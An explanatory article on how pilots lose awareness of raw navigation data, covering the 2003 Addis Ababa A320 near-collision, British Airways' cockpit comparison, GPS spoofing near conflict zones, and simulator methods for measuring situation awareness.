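On 31 March 2003, a British Mediterranean Airways A320 with 75 people on board came within 56 feet of a ridge near Addis Ababa, at night and in cloud. The crew had checked the raw data throughout, but the data were wrong. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch traced the error to the airport's VOR beacon. According to its *Report on the accident to Airbus A-320-231, G-MEDA*, technicians had opened the antenna's housing a few weeks earlier and resealed it with the wrong sealant. Water got in during the first heavy rain. A monitor should have shut the beacon down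 once its bearing was more than 1° out, but construction work had cut the monitor's cables.

The aircraft had no GPS, so near the airport its FMS corrected the inertial position using only this VOR and its DME. The map, the terrain display and the terrain-warning computer all used the corrected position. The commander's screen showed the raw VOR deviation and the co-pilot's showed the map. Before each approach, the pilots compared the FMS position with the VOR and DME, as Airbus's manual instructed. They agreed because the FMS position had been corrected using the same VOR and DME. According to the manual, the check "verifies and quantifies" the accuracy of the computed position, but the AAIB concluded that it could not do so when the beacon was at fault.

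The next day, with the runway in sight, the crew saw that the VOR was 30° out on the inbound course. Six miles from the beacon, a 30° error puts the aircraft about 3.0 miles to one side (6 × sin 30°). In the AAIB's reconstruction, the FMS position was also about 3 miles out. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, had earlier put the aircraft around 2.6 miles north of its intended position in a notice to airlines, *Flight Operations Department Communication 16/2003* (2003).

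The co-pilot also checked the altitude against the DME distance, as the chart required, and they matched. This check could not reveal a sideways error, because the aircraft could be at the same DME distance over either the ridge or the valley.

One conflicting radio reading came from the aircraft's direction finder, whose needle points to an older, simpler type of beacon that the FMS does not use. The needle showed that the aircraft was to the right of the approach course. The pilots disregarded it because the weather radar showed thunderstorms in the same direction, and electrical storms can disturb these needles. The AAIB judged that the needle was probably right and that the crew's decision was understandable.

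The crew had already abandoned a first approach, during which the VOR indication fluctuated and then disappeared. They asked the controller whether the beacon was working and were told it was. On the second approach, the radio altimeter saved them. It measures height above the ground directly below and does not depend on the position estimate. An automatic voice called out 1,000 feet and, 11 seconds later, 400 feet. The commander gave the standard reply, "check", then took four or five seconds to realise that 400 feet was far too low for that stage of the approach, and began to climb.

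The terrain-warning computer was looking up the ground height at the wrong position, and its figure was more than 1,000 feet too low. With accurate position data, it would have given its first caution 32 seconds before the aircraft was closest to the ground. Its only alert came at about the time the commander began the climb.

According to the AAIB's analysis, the FMS rejected the VOR several times because the readings failed its tests. Each time, it kept using the last correction it had accepted, which was already a bad one, and later resumed using the VOR. It had no message to warn pilots that it had rejected the beacon they were navigating by. The AAIB thought such a message might have prevented the near-collision.

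When the crew returned to Addis Ababa the next morning, they realigned the inertial systems, switched off VOR updating and let the FMS fly the approach track while they kept the airport in sight. The computed position was now right but the raw bearing was wrong, so a rule that pilots should always trust the needle over the map would have been dangerous. On the night of the incident, only the direction finder and the radio altimeter had given the crew an independent warning, and they had good reason to doubt the direction finder.

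The airline learned how low the aircraft had been only when it replayed the recorded flight data. It then stopped sending aircraft without GPS to Addis Ababa. Ethiopia was responsible for the formal investigation. According to the AAIB's *Bulletin Addendum* (2010), the British investigators published their own results, with six draft recommendations, in January 2008.

### British Airways compares its fleets

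These cases don't show whether crews with older instruments do better. Learmount reports a British Airways comparison of glass cockpits with older "clockwork" ones, which drew on the airline's own safety databases. The airline took account of an FAA study published in 1996, so the comparison came after that and involved aircraft and warning systems that are now old.

Adjusted for the number of flights, glass-cockpit aircraft had 3.5 times as many ground-proximity alerts at night or in cloud as the older aircraft. All of these alerts occurred on approach, when the aircraft was closing on the ground too fast.

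Crews in glass cockpits made slightly fewer navigation errors than crews in older cockpits, but they found them later. Across both groups, crews corrected 30 percent of the errors before the aircraft deviated from its route. Crews in older cockpits were twice as likely to catch an error that early, and glass-cockpit crews were twice as likely to discover it only after the aircraft had deviated.

Glass cockpits could produce fewer errors than older ones and still produce more deviations, because their crews caught a smaller share of errors in time. If each group had contributed the same number of errors, an average of 30 percent caught in time and a ratio of two to one would mean that crews caught 40 percent in older cockpits and 20 percent in glass cockpits. If "slightly fewer" meant 90 errors in glass cockpits for every 100 in older ones, the older cockpits would have 60 deviations and the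 glass cockpits 72 (90 × 0.8). The equal numbers and the 10 percent difference are assumptions, not British Airways figures.

The airline also searched its incident reports for signs of how well crews understood their surroundings, the automation's modes and the aircraft's systems. It rated the crews of older aircraft higher on all three. One of its explanations was that pilots had come to rely on the navigation display for the picture of the flight they used to keep in their heads. It recommended several habits, including tuning at least one beacon by hand on each departure and arrival.

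These numbers warrant caution because dividing by the number of flights corrects for how much each fleet flew, but not for where it flew. If the glass-cockpit fleet served more airports with hills near the approach, it would have had more alerts even if its crews were equally attentive. The fleets may also have differed in their warning equipment, their pilots' experience and how often they landed at night.

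The number of alerts also matters, and Learmount does not give it. With equal numbers of flights, 7 alerts against 2 would produce the same ratio as 70 against 20. With 70 and 20, the 95 percent range for the true ratio would run from about 2.1 to 5.8. With 7 and 2, it would run from below 1 to well above 10, so chance alone could explain the difference.

Voluntary reports add another bias. Pilots can report only errors they know about, and they are more likely to report one that led to a deviation than one they fixed in seconds. The 30 percent figure is therefore probably too low. The bias could be stronger in glass cockpits. A pilot who sees a kink in the white line and corrects it before pressing the execute key may not think of it as an error. If such corrections go unreported, the records will exaggerate how late glass-cockpit crews find their mistakes.

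The comparison is some evidence that the displays caused the difference, but it doesn't prove it. Late detection is the result that best fits the theory of lost raw-data awareness. The higher alert rate could have the same cause, but hilly destinations would explain it just as well.

### How common the problem is among accidents

In its 2013 analysis of many accidents, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that pilots were out of the control loop in more than half and had reduced situation awareness in more than half. Overconfidence in automated systems was a factor in about a quarter. These shares overlap because one accident can have all three factors.

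None of the categories is the same as loss of raw-data awareness. In 2009, for example, a Northwest Airlines A320 overflew Minneapolis by about 150 miles while its pilots discussed crew schedules over their laptops, as AeroSafety World recounts. The pilots had lost track of the flight, but a glance at the map would have shown them where they were, without any need for raw data. The shares therefore show that crews often lose track of the flight before an accident, but not how often a raw reading would have corrected the error.

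The group studied how crews manage the flight path with modern equipment. It used investigators' reports on accidents and major incidents, confidential reports to NASA that it found with a keyword search, and observers' records of airline flights. Because the group collected the accidents for this purpose, they are not a random sample of all accidents, and they are even less representative of all flights.

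Even a perfect sample of accidents would not give the risk. Let *s* be the share of accidents in which pilots were out of the loop, and *b* the share of all flights on which they are. Being out of the loop then multiplies the chance of an accident by

$$\frac{s\,(1-b)}{b\,(1-s)}$$

If *s* is one half, this reduces to (1 − *b*)/*b*. If pilots are out of the loop on 10 percent of flights, the factor is 9. If they are out of the loop on half of all flights, the factor is 1, which means no added risk. Above one half, it falls below 1. The accident reports provide *s* but not *b*. Observers on ordinary flights could in principle estimate *b*, but they would have difficulty telling from a spare cockpit seat whether a quiet pilot is following the flight or has stopped thinking about it.

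Hindsight may also inflate *s*. Investigators study every remark a crashed crew made, but nobody studies uneventful flights that closely. The most successful rescues, in which a pilot notices a discrepancy and corrects it without incident, may leave no record.

Data from the A320 in the Addis Ababa incident give a rough rate for large errors in computed position. Its terrain-warning computer had stored data from 1,683 landings. An aircraft that has just landed must be on a runway, so such data can reveal a wrong computed position. The AAIB reported an error of more than 1.5 miles on one landing in Armenia and more than 1 mile on another at Baku. That is about one large error per 840 landings. The rate comes from a single aircraft without GPS and leaves out approaches that ended in a go-around, as both did at Addis Ababa. It does suggest that a pilot flying such an aircraft could go years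 without seeing a large map shift, even though an airline would meet them regularly.

### The safety record

But in 2013 the working group also called commercial aviation the safest transportation system in the world, with the lowest accident rate in its history, and gave autopilots, flight directors and flight management systems significant credit for this. That record would be hard to explain if computed pictures had made flying much more dangerous overall.

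The record cannot show how much of the improvement came from the FMS, because other equipment and training changed over the same decades. Ground-proximity warnings arrived in the 1970s, and in 1991 Honeywell introduced a version that warns of terrain ahead of the aircraft. Not every measure has improved. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada counted 129 accidents in Canada from 2000 to 2009 in which an aircraft under pilot control hit land or water, or about 13 a year, followed by 13 in 2010 and 14 in 2011. Those totals combine airliners and small aircraft, so they are only loosely relevant to crews with an FMS.

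Two of the three cases also partly support more integration. At Cali the computer had the aircraft's correct position, and at Resolute Bay the GPS did. A terrain display using those positions would probably have shown the high ground in time. Aeronautica Civil recommended such a display. The Resolute Bay aircraft's old warning system gave its first alert 4.1 seconds before impact, and the aircraft was due to receive a newer system at its next major maintenance check. A better computer-generated display might have been the more practical safeguard for crews who had missed or dismissed the raw readings.

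The aircraft at Addis Ababa already had a terrain display, but it showed safe terrain along a path that crossed a ridge. In February 2004 Airbus strongly encouraged airlines to use GPS as a position source for their terrain-warning systems. Using GPS protects against a faulty ground beacon, but not against jamming or false satellite signals.

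## Satellite signal interference and false positions

Since September 2023, GPS receivers on airliners have produced false positions near several conflict zones. The first reports came from northern Iraq. Within a year, pilots were encountering false signals over the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Baltic region and the border between India and Pakistan. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, attributes nearly all of these signals to military units trying to mislead drones and missiles. The group found no case of false signals being aimed at a civil aircraft.

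The RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) reprints the definitions of jamming and spoofing from the FAA's 2026 resource guide. Jamming stops a receiver from picking up satellite signals. Spoofing imitates those signals, so the receiver may track false ones alongside the real ones or in their place. Crews often get a message when jamming causes the loss of satellite positioning, but during spoofing the system keeps giving them a position that is wrong. Current avionics give no specific alert for spoofing, according to CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the trade body for air traffic control providers.

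### From a false signal to a false map

A GPS receiver uses signals from at least four satellites to calculate its position and the error in its own clock. The signals carry no authentication, according to the FAA briefing note *GPS Interference*.

A spoofer often jams first, so that the receiver loses the real satellites, and then transmits imitation signals strong enough to be detected above the noise. The receiver locks on to these and calculates a false position, height and time. If every signal comes from the spoofer, the signals can all be consistent with one another, and the receiver's integrity monitoring then detects no fault.

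The receiver then passes the false position to the FMS, sometimes with a high integrity rating. A newer FMS may then give it priority over the other sources, with the same result as the false radio fix described earlier. The false position can also cause the FMS to reject the radio beacons that would contradict it. Suppose a DME station is 40 miles from the aircraft, but the false position is 250 miles from the station. The FMS calculates from the station's stored location that it is too far away and rejects it. Automatic tuning fails for the same reason, so the pilots may have to tune the beacon by hand.

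On some aircraft, the GPS error also affects the inertial position. A traditional inertial system does not use GPS in flight, so spoofing can affect it only by supplying a false starting position on the ground. Since about 2010, manufacturers have also fitted some aircraft, such as the Boeing 787, with hybrid systems that use GPS to correct inertial drift. These systems calculate both a hybrid position and a purely inertial one. Spoofing can corrupt the hybrid position, which the FMS is most likely to select. A pilot who checks GPS against the hybrid position may therefore find that they agree because both contain the same error. The purely inertial position still drifts, but it remains independent of GPS.

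### Clocks, orbits and terrain

A receiver calculates time as well as position, so a spoofer can change the aircraft's clock, sometimes by hours or to another date. Text messages between pilots and controllers carry a time stamp from that clock, and ground computers may reject messages whose time stamps are too early or too late.

A wrong date can also cause trouble long after the aircraft has left the area. Each satellite broadcasts data about its own orbit, which the receiver stores until the data expire. OPSGROUP gives an example in which the receiver is tracking satellites 1 to 10 when a spoofer jams them and imitates satellites 13 to 20, sending false orbit data that expire hours too late. Once the aircraft is out of range, the receiver picks up satellites 1 to 10 again and the position looks right. An hour or more later, some of the real satellites 13 to 20 rise above the horizon. The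 receiver combines their signals with the false orbits in its memory, and the position goes wrong again. Integrity monitoring can exclude the first bad satellite, but it can't exclude the bad satellites once they are the majority.

OPSGROUP considers this sequence plausible but unproven. It cites a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024 that encountered spoofing early on, after which its broadcast track remained erratic for the rest of the flight. A normal-looking GPS page is therefore weak evidence that the receiver has recovered.

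GPS spoofing can also trigger false terrain warnings. The look-ahead function compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and uses GPS altitude to judge the clearance. If the false altitude is near ground level, the terrain computer can sound a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is cruising at 37,000 feet. Spoofing does not affect the older, basic function, which measures height with the radio altimeter. Deselecting GPS in the FMS does not protect the terrain computer, because that setting controls only what the FMS uses, but OPSGROUP found that many pilots thought it did.

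### One flight, from first symptom to recovery

In the example below, a crew flying from Asia to Europe unexpectedly encounters spoofing over the Black Sea. The sequence is a composite that follows OPSGROUP's crew guidance, which collects advice from pilots and manufacturers and defers to company procedures. Beauchamp notes in *FAA Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Interference Resource Guide* that the FAA's 2026 guide is not binding either. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the guide's warning signs include time shifts, position disagreements and false terrain warnings.

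The first symptom is a GPS failure message, because jamming usually comes before spoofing. The FMS continues on its other sources, and the map stays roughly right. Some minutes later the GPS signal returns and appears to have recovered. Then the captain's clock jumps, the wind arrow on the navigation display becomes implausible, and the GPS symbol drifts away from the FMS and inertial symbols. OPSGROUP reproduces a photograph taken at this stage in an A320 over Iraq, when the FMS position was still correct but the GPS showed a ground speed of zero.

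A rapid rise in the system's uncertainty figure can be a useful sign of spoofing, but a steady figure does not rule it out. If the FMS has accepted the false position, the crew may first notice a problem when the autopilot starts a turn that is not on the route.

Pilots can select heading mode, so that the autopilot holds a compass direction while they work out what is wrong. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), an update from the European regulator EASA, warns that a crew under stress can become so absorbed in a technical problem that they lose track of the wider situation. The pilots then deselect GPS, and the hybrid inertial mode if the aircraft has one, and check which source the FMS is now using. They tell the controller, ask for confirmation of their position, and tune VOR and DME stations by hand. If company procedures allow, they inhibit the look-ahead terrain function while still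 at cruising altitude. They set a reminder to undo these changes at a particular waypoint rather than a particular time, because the clock may be wrong.

OPSGROUP suggests that crews reselect GPS only after its time, date, ground speed and position have been correct for about ten minutes. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) found that receivers exposed to interference often needed more than 30 minutes to recover.

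At the destination, the crew ask for an ILS approach instead of a satellite-based one, in case the receiver still holds false orbit data. They also agree beforehand which terrain alerts to obey at once. After landing, they record the interference so that engineers fully reset the receiver.

### How many flights

Published counts of interference use different definitions, so they do not form one trend. Using the positions that aircraft broadcast, OPSGROUP estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. Its total of 41,000 spoofed flights between 15 July and 15 August averages about 1,300 a day. CANSO cites OPSGROUP's report for more than 3,000 jamming and spoofing incidents a day, which does not match OPSGROUP's own figure.

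*How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, Hunt's April 2026 report for CNN, said GPS interference was affecting about 900 flights a day. That number came from Benoit Figuet, whose company also supplied data to OPSGROUP. It does not separate jamming from spoofing, so it cannot show whether spoofing has declined since 2024.

IATA, the airlines' association, counts losses of GPS signal in recorded flight data. The rate rose from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The latest rate equals one loss for every 17 or 18 flights, though a single flight can have several. These figures mostly measure jamming, because a spoofed receiver can report a false position without losing its signal. IATA was still developing a separate measure for spoofing in February 2026.

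In the most recent official count in Hunt's report, Finland's transport agency received 421 reports of GPS interference in January and February 2026, after 1,704 in all of 2025. The daily average rose from fewer than five to about seven, but pilots' willingness to report may also have changed. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office found in September 2026 that the FAA had no defined means of detecting all such threats in real time and could investigate only after someone reported an incident.

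One control region next to a conflict zone counted jamming and spoofing separately. CANSO puts the region's 2024 total at 2,653 reports, of which 799 were spoofing and the remaining 1,854 jamming. Controllers had to give headings to 513 of the aircraft whose crews could not navigate unaided, and 41 aircraft strayed sideways from their clearance. In one case, an aircraft cleared for a conventional departure to the east, over water, turned right instead of left, toward high ground and incoming traffic, and a controller turned it away.

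### Student pilots in a simulator

There is little experimental evidence on how pilots respond to spoofing. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested 30 student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. Seven were beginners without a licence, 14 held a private licence, and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor rating. Each flew three scenarios alone in a simulated Cessna 172, a light aircraft with a glass cockpit.

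In the first scenario, false courses and distances led toward the wrong one of two airports in Fort Myers. The second took place in poor weather, with a false heading that led toward the parallel runway at Tampa and a displayed speed that was too high. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

A researcher used a stopwatch to time where the pilots looked. On average, they spent 70.7 percent of the time looking at the main flight display and the related course and time figures, and the rest looking at the map and at engine and standby instruments that did not depend on GPS. They took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond. All of them seem to have suspected a radio or instrument failure first, and some began the wrong emergency procedure or let the aircraft get dangerously slow or low. The more experienced pilots had fewer bad outcomes and were more willing to radio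 for help, but pilots at every level knew little about spoofing.

Average response times fell from 52.3 seconds for beginners to 46.9 for the middle level and 42.0 for the most experienced. Durieux and colleagues report this effect as highly significant, with an F statistic of 221.90 against a critical value of 7.71, but this appears to be a mistake. An analysis of variance gives exactly those two values if it compares the level numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times, which tests only whether the mean time (about 47) is larger than the mean level number (2). The paper does not give the spread of times within each level, so the ten-second difference could be due to chance.

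The gaze figures are also rough because an observer with a stopwatch cannot reliably follow glances that last a fraction of a second. One analyst marked each pilot "yes" or "no" for biases such as overconfidence. Durieux and colleagues treat these unvalidated codes as exploratory and say the codes do not establish that any bias was present.

The scenarios differ from airline spoofing in several ways. The researchers could not falsify the moving map, so in the first scenario the map was right and the numbers beside it were wrong, which is the reverse of what an airline crew faces in a map shift. The second and third scenarios falsified airspeed, which an aircraft measures from air pressure, not GPS. The students also had no second pilot, controller or alarm. The study shows that people who do not expect spoofing tend to attribute it to something else, but it does not show how quickly an airline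 crew would notice a shifted map.

### Learning to distrust the terrain warning

A false terrain warning is dangerous if the crew act on it. In April 2024 a crew approaching an airport in clear weather responded to one by climbing without clearance at about 4,700 feet per minute. They reached 6,500 feet, although the published procedure for an abandoned approach stopped at 2,000. In June another crew responded to a warning at 37,000 feet by climbing to 37,400, with opposing traffic at 38,000. CANSO, which describes both cases, adds that a terrain warning can suppress valid collision warnings.

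Ignoring the warning has a different danger, which grows with each false alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that the look-ahead function gives a false warning on one flight in 100 in an affected region and a true one on one flight in 100,000. A pilot would then be right to doubt 1,000 of every 1,001 warnings. That doubt is harmless at cruising height, where there is no ground to hit, but dangerous on approach. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 125 feet in five seconds of hesitation, more than twice the 56 feet by which the A320 at Addis Ababa cleared the ridge.

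OPSGROUP says that crews are already suspicious of these warnings and react late to them. About 70 percent of the 1,997 flight crew who answered its survey rated their concern about spoofing and safety as very high or extreme, though pilots who had encountered spoofing were probably more likely to answer. The loss of trust is well documented as an opinion, but its effect on reaction time remains unmeasured because neither group of reports includes timed responses to true warnings.

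Crews can limit the damage by treating the two warning functions differently. OPSGROUP advises them to follow every basic warning without delay, since the basic function relies on the radio altimeter. But both functions can issue a "pull up" warning, and a startled crew may have only seconds to tell which one triggered it.

### What is left to check against

Several readings remain usable during spoofing. A hand-tuned VOR still gives a bearing, a DME gives a distance, and the ILS beams lead to the runway. A purely inertial position is also available on many aircraft, and the radio and barometric altimeters give height without satellites. A controller's radar is usually independent of satellites too, but in August 2024 spoofing disturbed the clocks of three of the five radars serving one control centre, and every target on a sector's screen jumped back to an earlier position for about five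 seconds.

Looking outside also helps, but a wrong map can still mislead pilots who do. Several crews told OPSGROUP that they had nearly landed on the wrong parallel runway during visual approaches after a map shift.

These checks depend on ground equipment that states have been gradually withdrawing as satellite navigation has spread. OPSGROUP warns that VOR and DME stations may already be hundreds of miles apart in some spoofing areas. CANSO considers the conventional network often inadequate for continuous area navigation without satellites, and recommends keeping a reduced version of it. Its priorities for airliners are DME stations and ILS at selected runways, and it recommends keeping VORs for aircraft that cannot navigate using several DMEs.

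That order makes sense for the FMS, which can compute a position from two DME distances. It works less well for a pilot checking the map by hand, because a single DME distance may not reveal a sideways error, as happened at Addis Ababa, and without a VOR the pilot has no bearing. A network that meets the FMS's needs may therefore leave the pilot with fewer readings that are easy to interpret.

Airports also need ground-based landing aids. Hunt reports that Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its own.

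### Two fatal flights

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 lost GPS about half an hour after leaving Baku for Grozny, and then received false positions. Grozny was in dense fog. The pilots asked for headings to an approach using a non-directional beacon, which provides a bearing but no glide path. They abandoned one attempt as unstable and asked for another. The controller told them to expect a satellite-based approach, although they had just reported losing both GPS receivers. They gave up on landing at Grozny, and a missile then struck the aircraft. The damaged aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

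The missile brought the aircraft down, not the interference. However, Figuet and Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation both told Hunt that the crew would probably have landed at Grozny if GPS had been working. This is informed opinion rather than an investigator's finding.

In the second crash, on 14 May 2026, a Beech King Air C90 air ambulance went down near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reports, citing the NTSB, that the US military was jamming GPS in the area during the flight. The crew said they had lost GPS and asked the controller for headings, and three other aircraft also reported losing it. A controller asked the military to stop before the crew received clearance for a visual approach.

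The Department of the Interior's safety bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says the jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation capability. *GNSS Interference*, from the training company FlightSafety, notes that the preliminary report does not establish how much jamming contributed to the accident. As of late September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

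### Spoofing alerts for the cockpit

Some airlines detect spoofing from the ground, using computers to check the messages an aircraft sends automatically for wrong clock times. Staff then warn the crew by text. Pilots also use alerting apps and handheld GPS units. A unit placed low in the cockpit, where it receives signals only from satellites high overhead, may not pick up a spoofing transmitter near the horizon. But the handheld unit can still be spoofed, so its agreement with the aircraft's GPS is weak evidence that the position is correct.

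A built-in detector could compare the satellite position with the purely inertial one, or check whether the signals' frequency shifts fit the aircraft's speed. Sudden jumps are easy to catch. Suppose an alarm sounds when the two positions differ by 5 miles, a gap that ordinary drift might produce after two hours. The alarm would sound at once for a false position 100 miles away. Ignoring inertial drift, it would take two and a half hours to sound for one that moved away at 2 miles an hour. A detector has to handle more than jumps, because OPSGROUP has recorded false positions that stand still, move in circles or follow realistic paths.

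A tighter limit would catch slow errors sooner but raise more false alarms. EASA's *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations* (2026) tells helicopter pilots to treat every integrity warning as real, which they will find harder if a new alert is often wrong.

Receivers that use several frequencies and satellite systems would make spoofing harder, though OPSGROUP expects spoofers to adapt quickly. Signal authentication would address the weakness more directly by letting a receiver check who sent a signal. ICAO's *GNSS vulnerability*, a 2024 working paper from the UN's aviation agency, lists new standards for receivers that better resist interference but says compliant equipment is unlikely to become widespread in the short term. In 2026 CANSO was still asking for standards under which avionics would detect spoofing by comparing positions from several sources.

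## How awareness of raw data is measured

Pilots now have to compare positions from several sources themselves. It is hard to find out how often they do this, because a loss of raw-data awareness doesn't show on an ordinary flight. Researchers therefore have to create a situation that exposes the loss, or infer it from what pilots remember, report and look at. Most of their studies concern situation awareness in general or awareness of the autopilot's modes, so they provide only indirect evidence about raw-data awareness.

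### Planted discrepancies

An experimenter can put an error into a simulated flight and time the crew's reaction. The simulator logs when the error begins and when the pilots first move a control, and a voice recording captures their first remark about it. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the FAA, describes an experiment by van Dijk and colleagues with six A320 crews. During a 25-minute flight, the airspeeds on the two pilots' displays slowly drifted apart. Pilots who spent more time cross-checking the other pilot's display found the fault sooner, but with only six crews, one or two unusual ones could have produced much of that correlation.

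Pilots may react to a planted error without having noticed the error itself. Dill, Young and colleagues, in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State*, tested 11 two-pilot airline crews in a NASA simulator modelled on the Boeing 787. In one scenario the radio altimeter failed at about 1,600 feet, and the automation held the engines at idle in response. The only signs on the displays were a small height figure and a change in the mode labels. Every crew eventually disconnected some of the automation, but several took 30 to 60 seconds, and some asked each other why the aircraft was behaving as it was. A crew could disconnect the automation because the aircraft was pitching oddly, without finding the bad reading.

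Counting detections has another drawback, which is that it rewards a crew for reporting everything. Suppose two crews each fly 40 approaches, 20 with a planted map error and 20 clean. The first crew reports 16 of the errors and raises 2 false alarms on the clean runs. The second reports 18 errors but raises 10 false alarms. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell faulty runs from clean ones, called d′, from the readiness to report:

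$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it. For the first crew, d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.10), or 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. For the second crew, it is z(0.90) − z(0.50), or 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. The first crew discriminates better, although it found fewer errors. A crew that reported errors equally often on faulty and clean runs would score zero.

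Even 40 approaches give only a rough estimate. Each of these scores has a standard error of about 0.5, so the 95 percent range for the difference between the crews runs from about −0.5 to 2.2, which includes zero. At the same rates, each crew would need about 50 faulty and 50 clean runs for that range to exclude zero.

The example also suggests why a good detection rate in a simulator may not carry over to airline service. The A320 in the Addis Ababa incident had about one large position error per 840 landings. At that rate, the first crew's 10 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 84 false alarms for each real error, and few pilots would keep reporting so freely. If the crew became more reluctant to report and raised a false alarm on only one error-free flight in 1,000, its hit rate would fall from 80 percent to about 17 percent, even with d′ unchanged at 2.12.

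### Stopping the simulator to ask questions

Mica Endsley, who proposed the three levels of situation awareness, also developed a way to test them. The experimenter stops the simulator at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks the pilot about the flight. The experimenter can then learn what the pilot knew without waiting for an error to have consequences.

In the New Zealand master's thesis *Pilot Situation Awareness of Commercial Aircraft Flight Management Systems*, Smith (2000) used this method to test how well airline pilots keep track of the FMS. Four of the 500 pilots invited took part. They flew a generic twin-engined aircraft on a desktop computer, with a mouse and no outside view. After a practice flight, each pilot made two scored flights with seven stops in all. At each stop, the experimenter covered the screen with a cloth, and the pilot had up to two minutes to answer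 questions drawn in random order from a set of 27. The correct answers came from photographs of the screen taken during the flight.

The pilots answered 121 of 130 questions about the FMS correctly (93 percent), but only 70 of 94 about "primary data" (74 percent). Primary data are what a pilot would use to fly without automation, such as altitude, airspeed, heading and radio-aid tracks. All four pilots did worse on primary data. When asked for a primary value such as altitude, each said at least once that they had "no idea", and most then estimated it from something else they knew. Many of the altitude estimates were off by 1,000 to 1,200 feet.

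This would be expected if the FMS drew pilots' attention away from the underlying readings, but the experiment can't establish that it did. Smith had asked the pilots to use as much automation as possible. The form of the questions also mattered. The pilots got 94 percent right on the five questions about what the aircraft would do next, which were all true-or-false, and 80 percent right on questions about current readings and settings, several of which required a number. A pilot who knows 88 percent of the answers to true-or-false questions and guesses the rest will score 94 percent on average. Smith draws no firm conclusion from four pilots. If there were no real difference, all four pilots' scores would still differ in the same direction one time in eight.

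One of the questions most relevant to raw-data awareness was dropped. It asked about a radio beacon that most of the pilots had not tuned because the simulator had no instrument to display it.

A more basic limitation of freeze questions about raw data is that they test memory. Pilots have little reason to remember a bearing they can read in a second, and they may remember it without ever having compared it with the map. Asking whether the bearing and the map agree would be a better test, but it would also prompt pilots to check before the next freeze. Endsley's method reduces this effect by mixing questions about every part of the flight.

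Because a real flight cannot be stopped, some researchers have looked for bodily signs of awareness instead. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, recorded brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance in 31 people, seven of whom had flown an aircraft. Each person completed 12 short trials of a simplified flying task and answered 18 yes-or-no questions after each one. The researchers then used the recordings to build a model and tested how well it predicted scores on trials that were not used to build it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the model reached 0.36 for the total score, 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension and 0.26 for foreseeing what comes next. Such sensors are unlikely to measure raw-data awareness well, since noticing that two readings disagree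 depends on comprehension.

### Self-ratings

Asking pilots to rate their own awareness takes little effort and need not interrupt the flight. Van Dijk's study used two such rating scales alongside the planted airspeed fault. But a pilot who hasn't noticed that the map is wrong has no reason to give a low rating. Suppose eight of ten crews miss a map shift and rate their awareness 9 out of 10, while the two that notice it spend several anxious minutes working out where they are and rate theirs 5. The average would be a reassuring 8.2, and the lowest ratings would come from the only crews that knew about the error.

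Ratings record confidence, which is useful if the researcher can compare it with factual answers. A pilot who is two miles wrong about the aircraft's position is in more danger if certain than if doubtful.

### Eye tracking

An eye tracker uses cameras to estimate, many times a second, where a pilot is looking. Researchers divide the cockpit into areas, such as the altimeter or the map, and calculate how often the pilot looks at each, for how long and in what order.

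*Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots' expertise* (Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse, 2021) compared 16 airline pilots, who had 4,322 flight hours on average, with 16 people from an aerospace engineering school who had never flown. Each made three four-minute landings by hand in a simulator resembling an A320. On two of the landings, they also had to read out the distance from a radio beacon at regular intervals. This is a raw-data task, but it doesn't require comparing the distance with anything. The pilots missed 0.7 readouts on average, and the non-pilots missed 2.8. The pilots also made more looks per landing (188 against 138) and spent less time on each (1.1 seconds against 1.5).

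A computer program could tell pilots from non-pilots with 91.7 percent accuracy, using the order of their glances. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers tried several programs on data from the same 32 people and reported the best result. They also acknowledge that comparing airline pilots with people who have never flown can exaggerate the differences.

What makes a good scan is less clear. Lounis and colleagues expected the pilots' scans to be more regular than the non-pilots', but the pilots' scans were less predictable. Sarter describes a later study by Harris and colleagues in which the more experienced of 18 airline pilots had more predictable scans. Both results may be right because the studies compared different groups, but an instructor could not judge a pilot by predictability alone.

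Fu, Peña and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, tested raw-data flying more directly. In a desktop simulation of a Cessna 172, 36 licensed pilots each flew one ILS approach to Seattle–Tacoma airport. The cloud base was at 400 feet and the flight director was off, so the pilots had to interpret the beam deviations themselves. The researchers scored each approach on how well the pilot kept to the localizer, the required height or glide slope, and a speed of 90 knots. By this measure, 22 of the 36 pilots succeeded.

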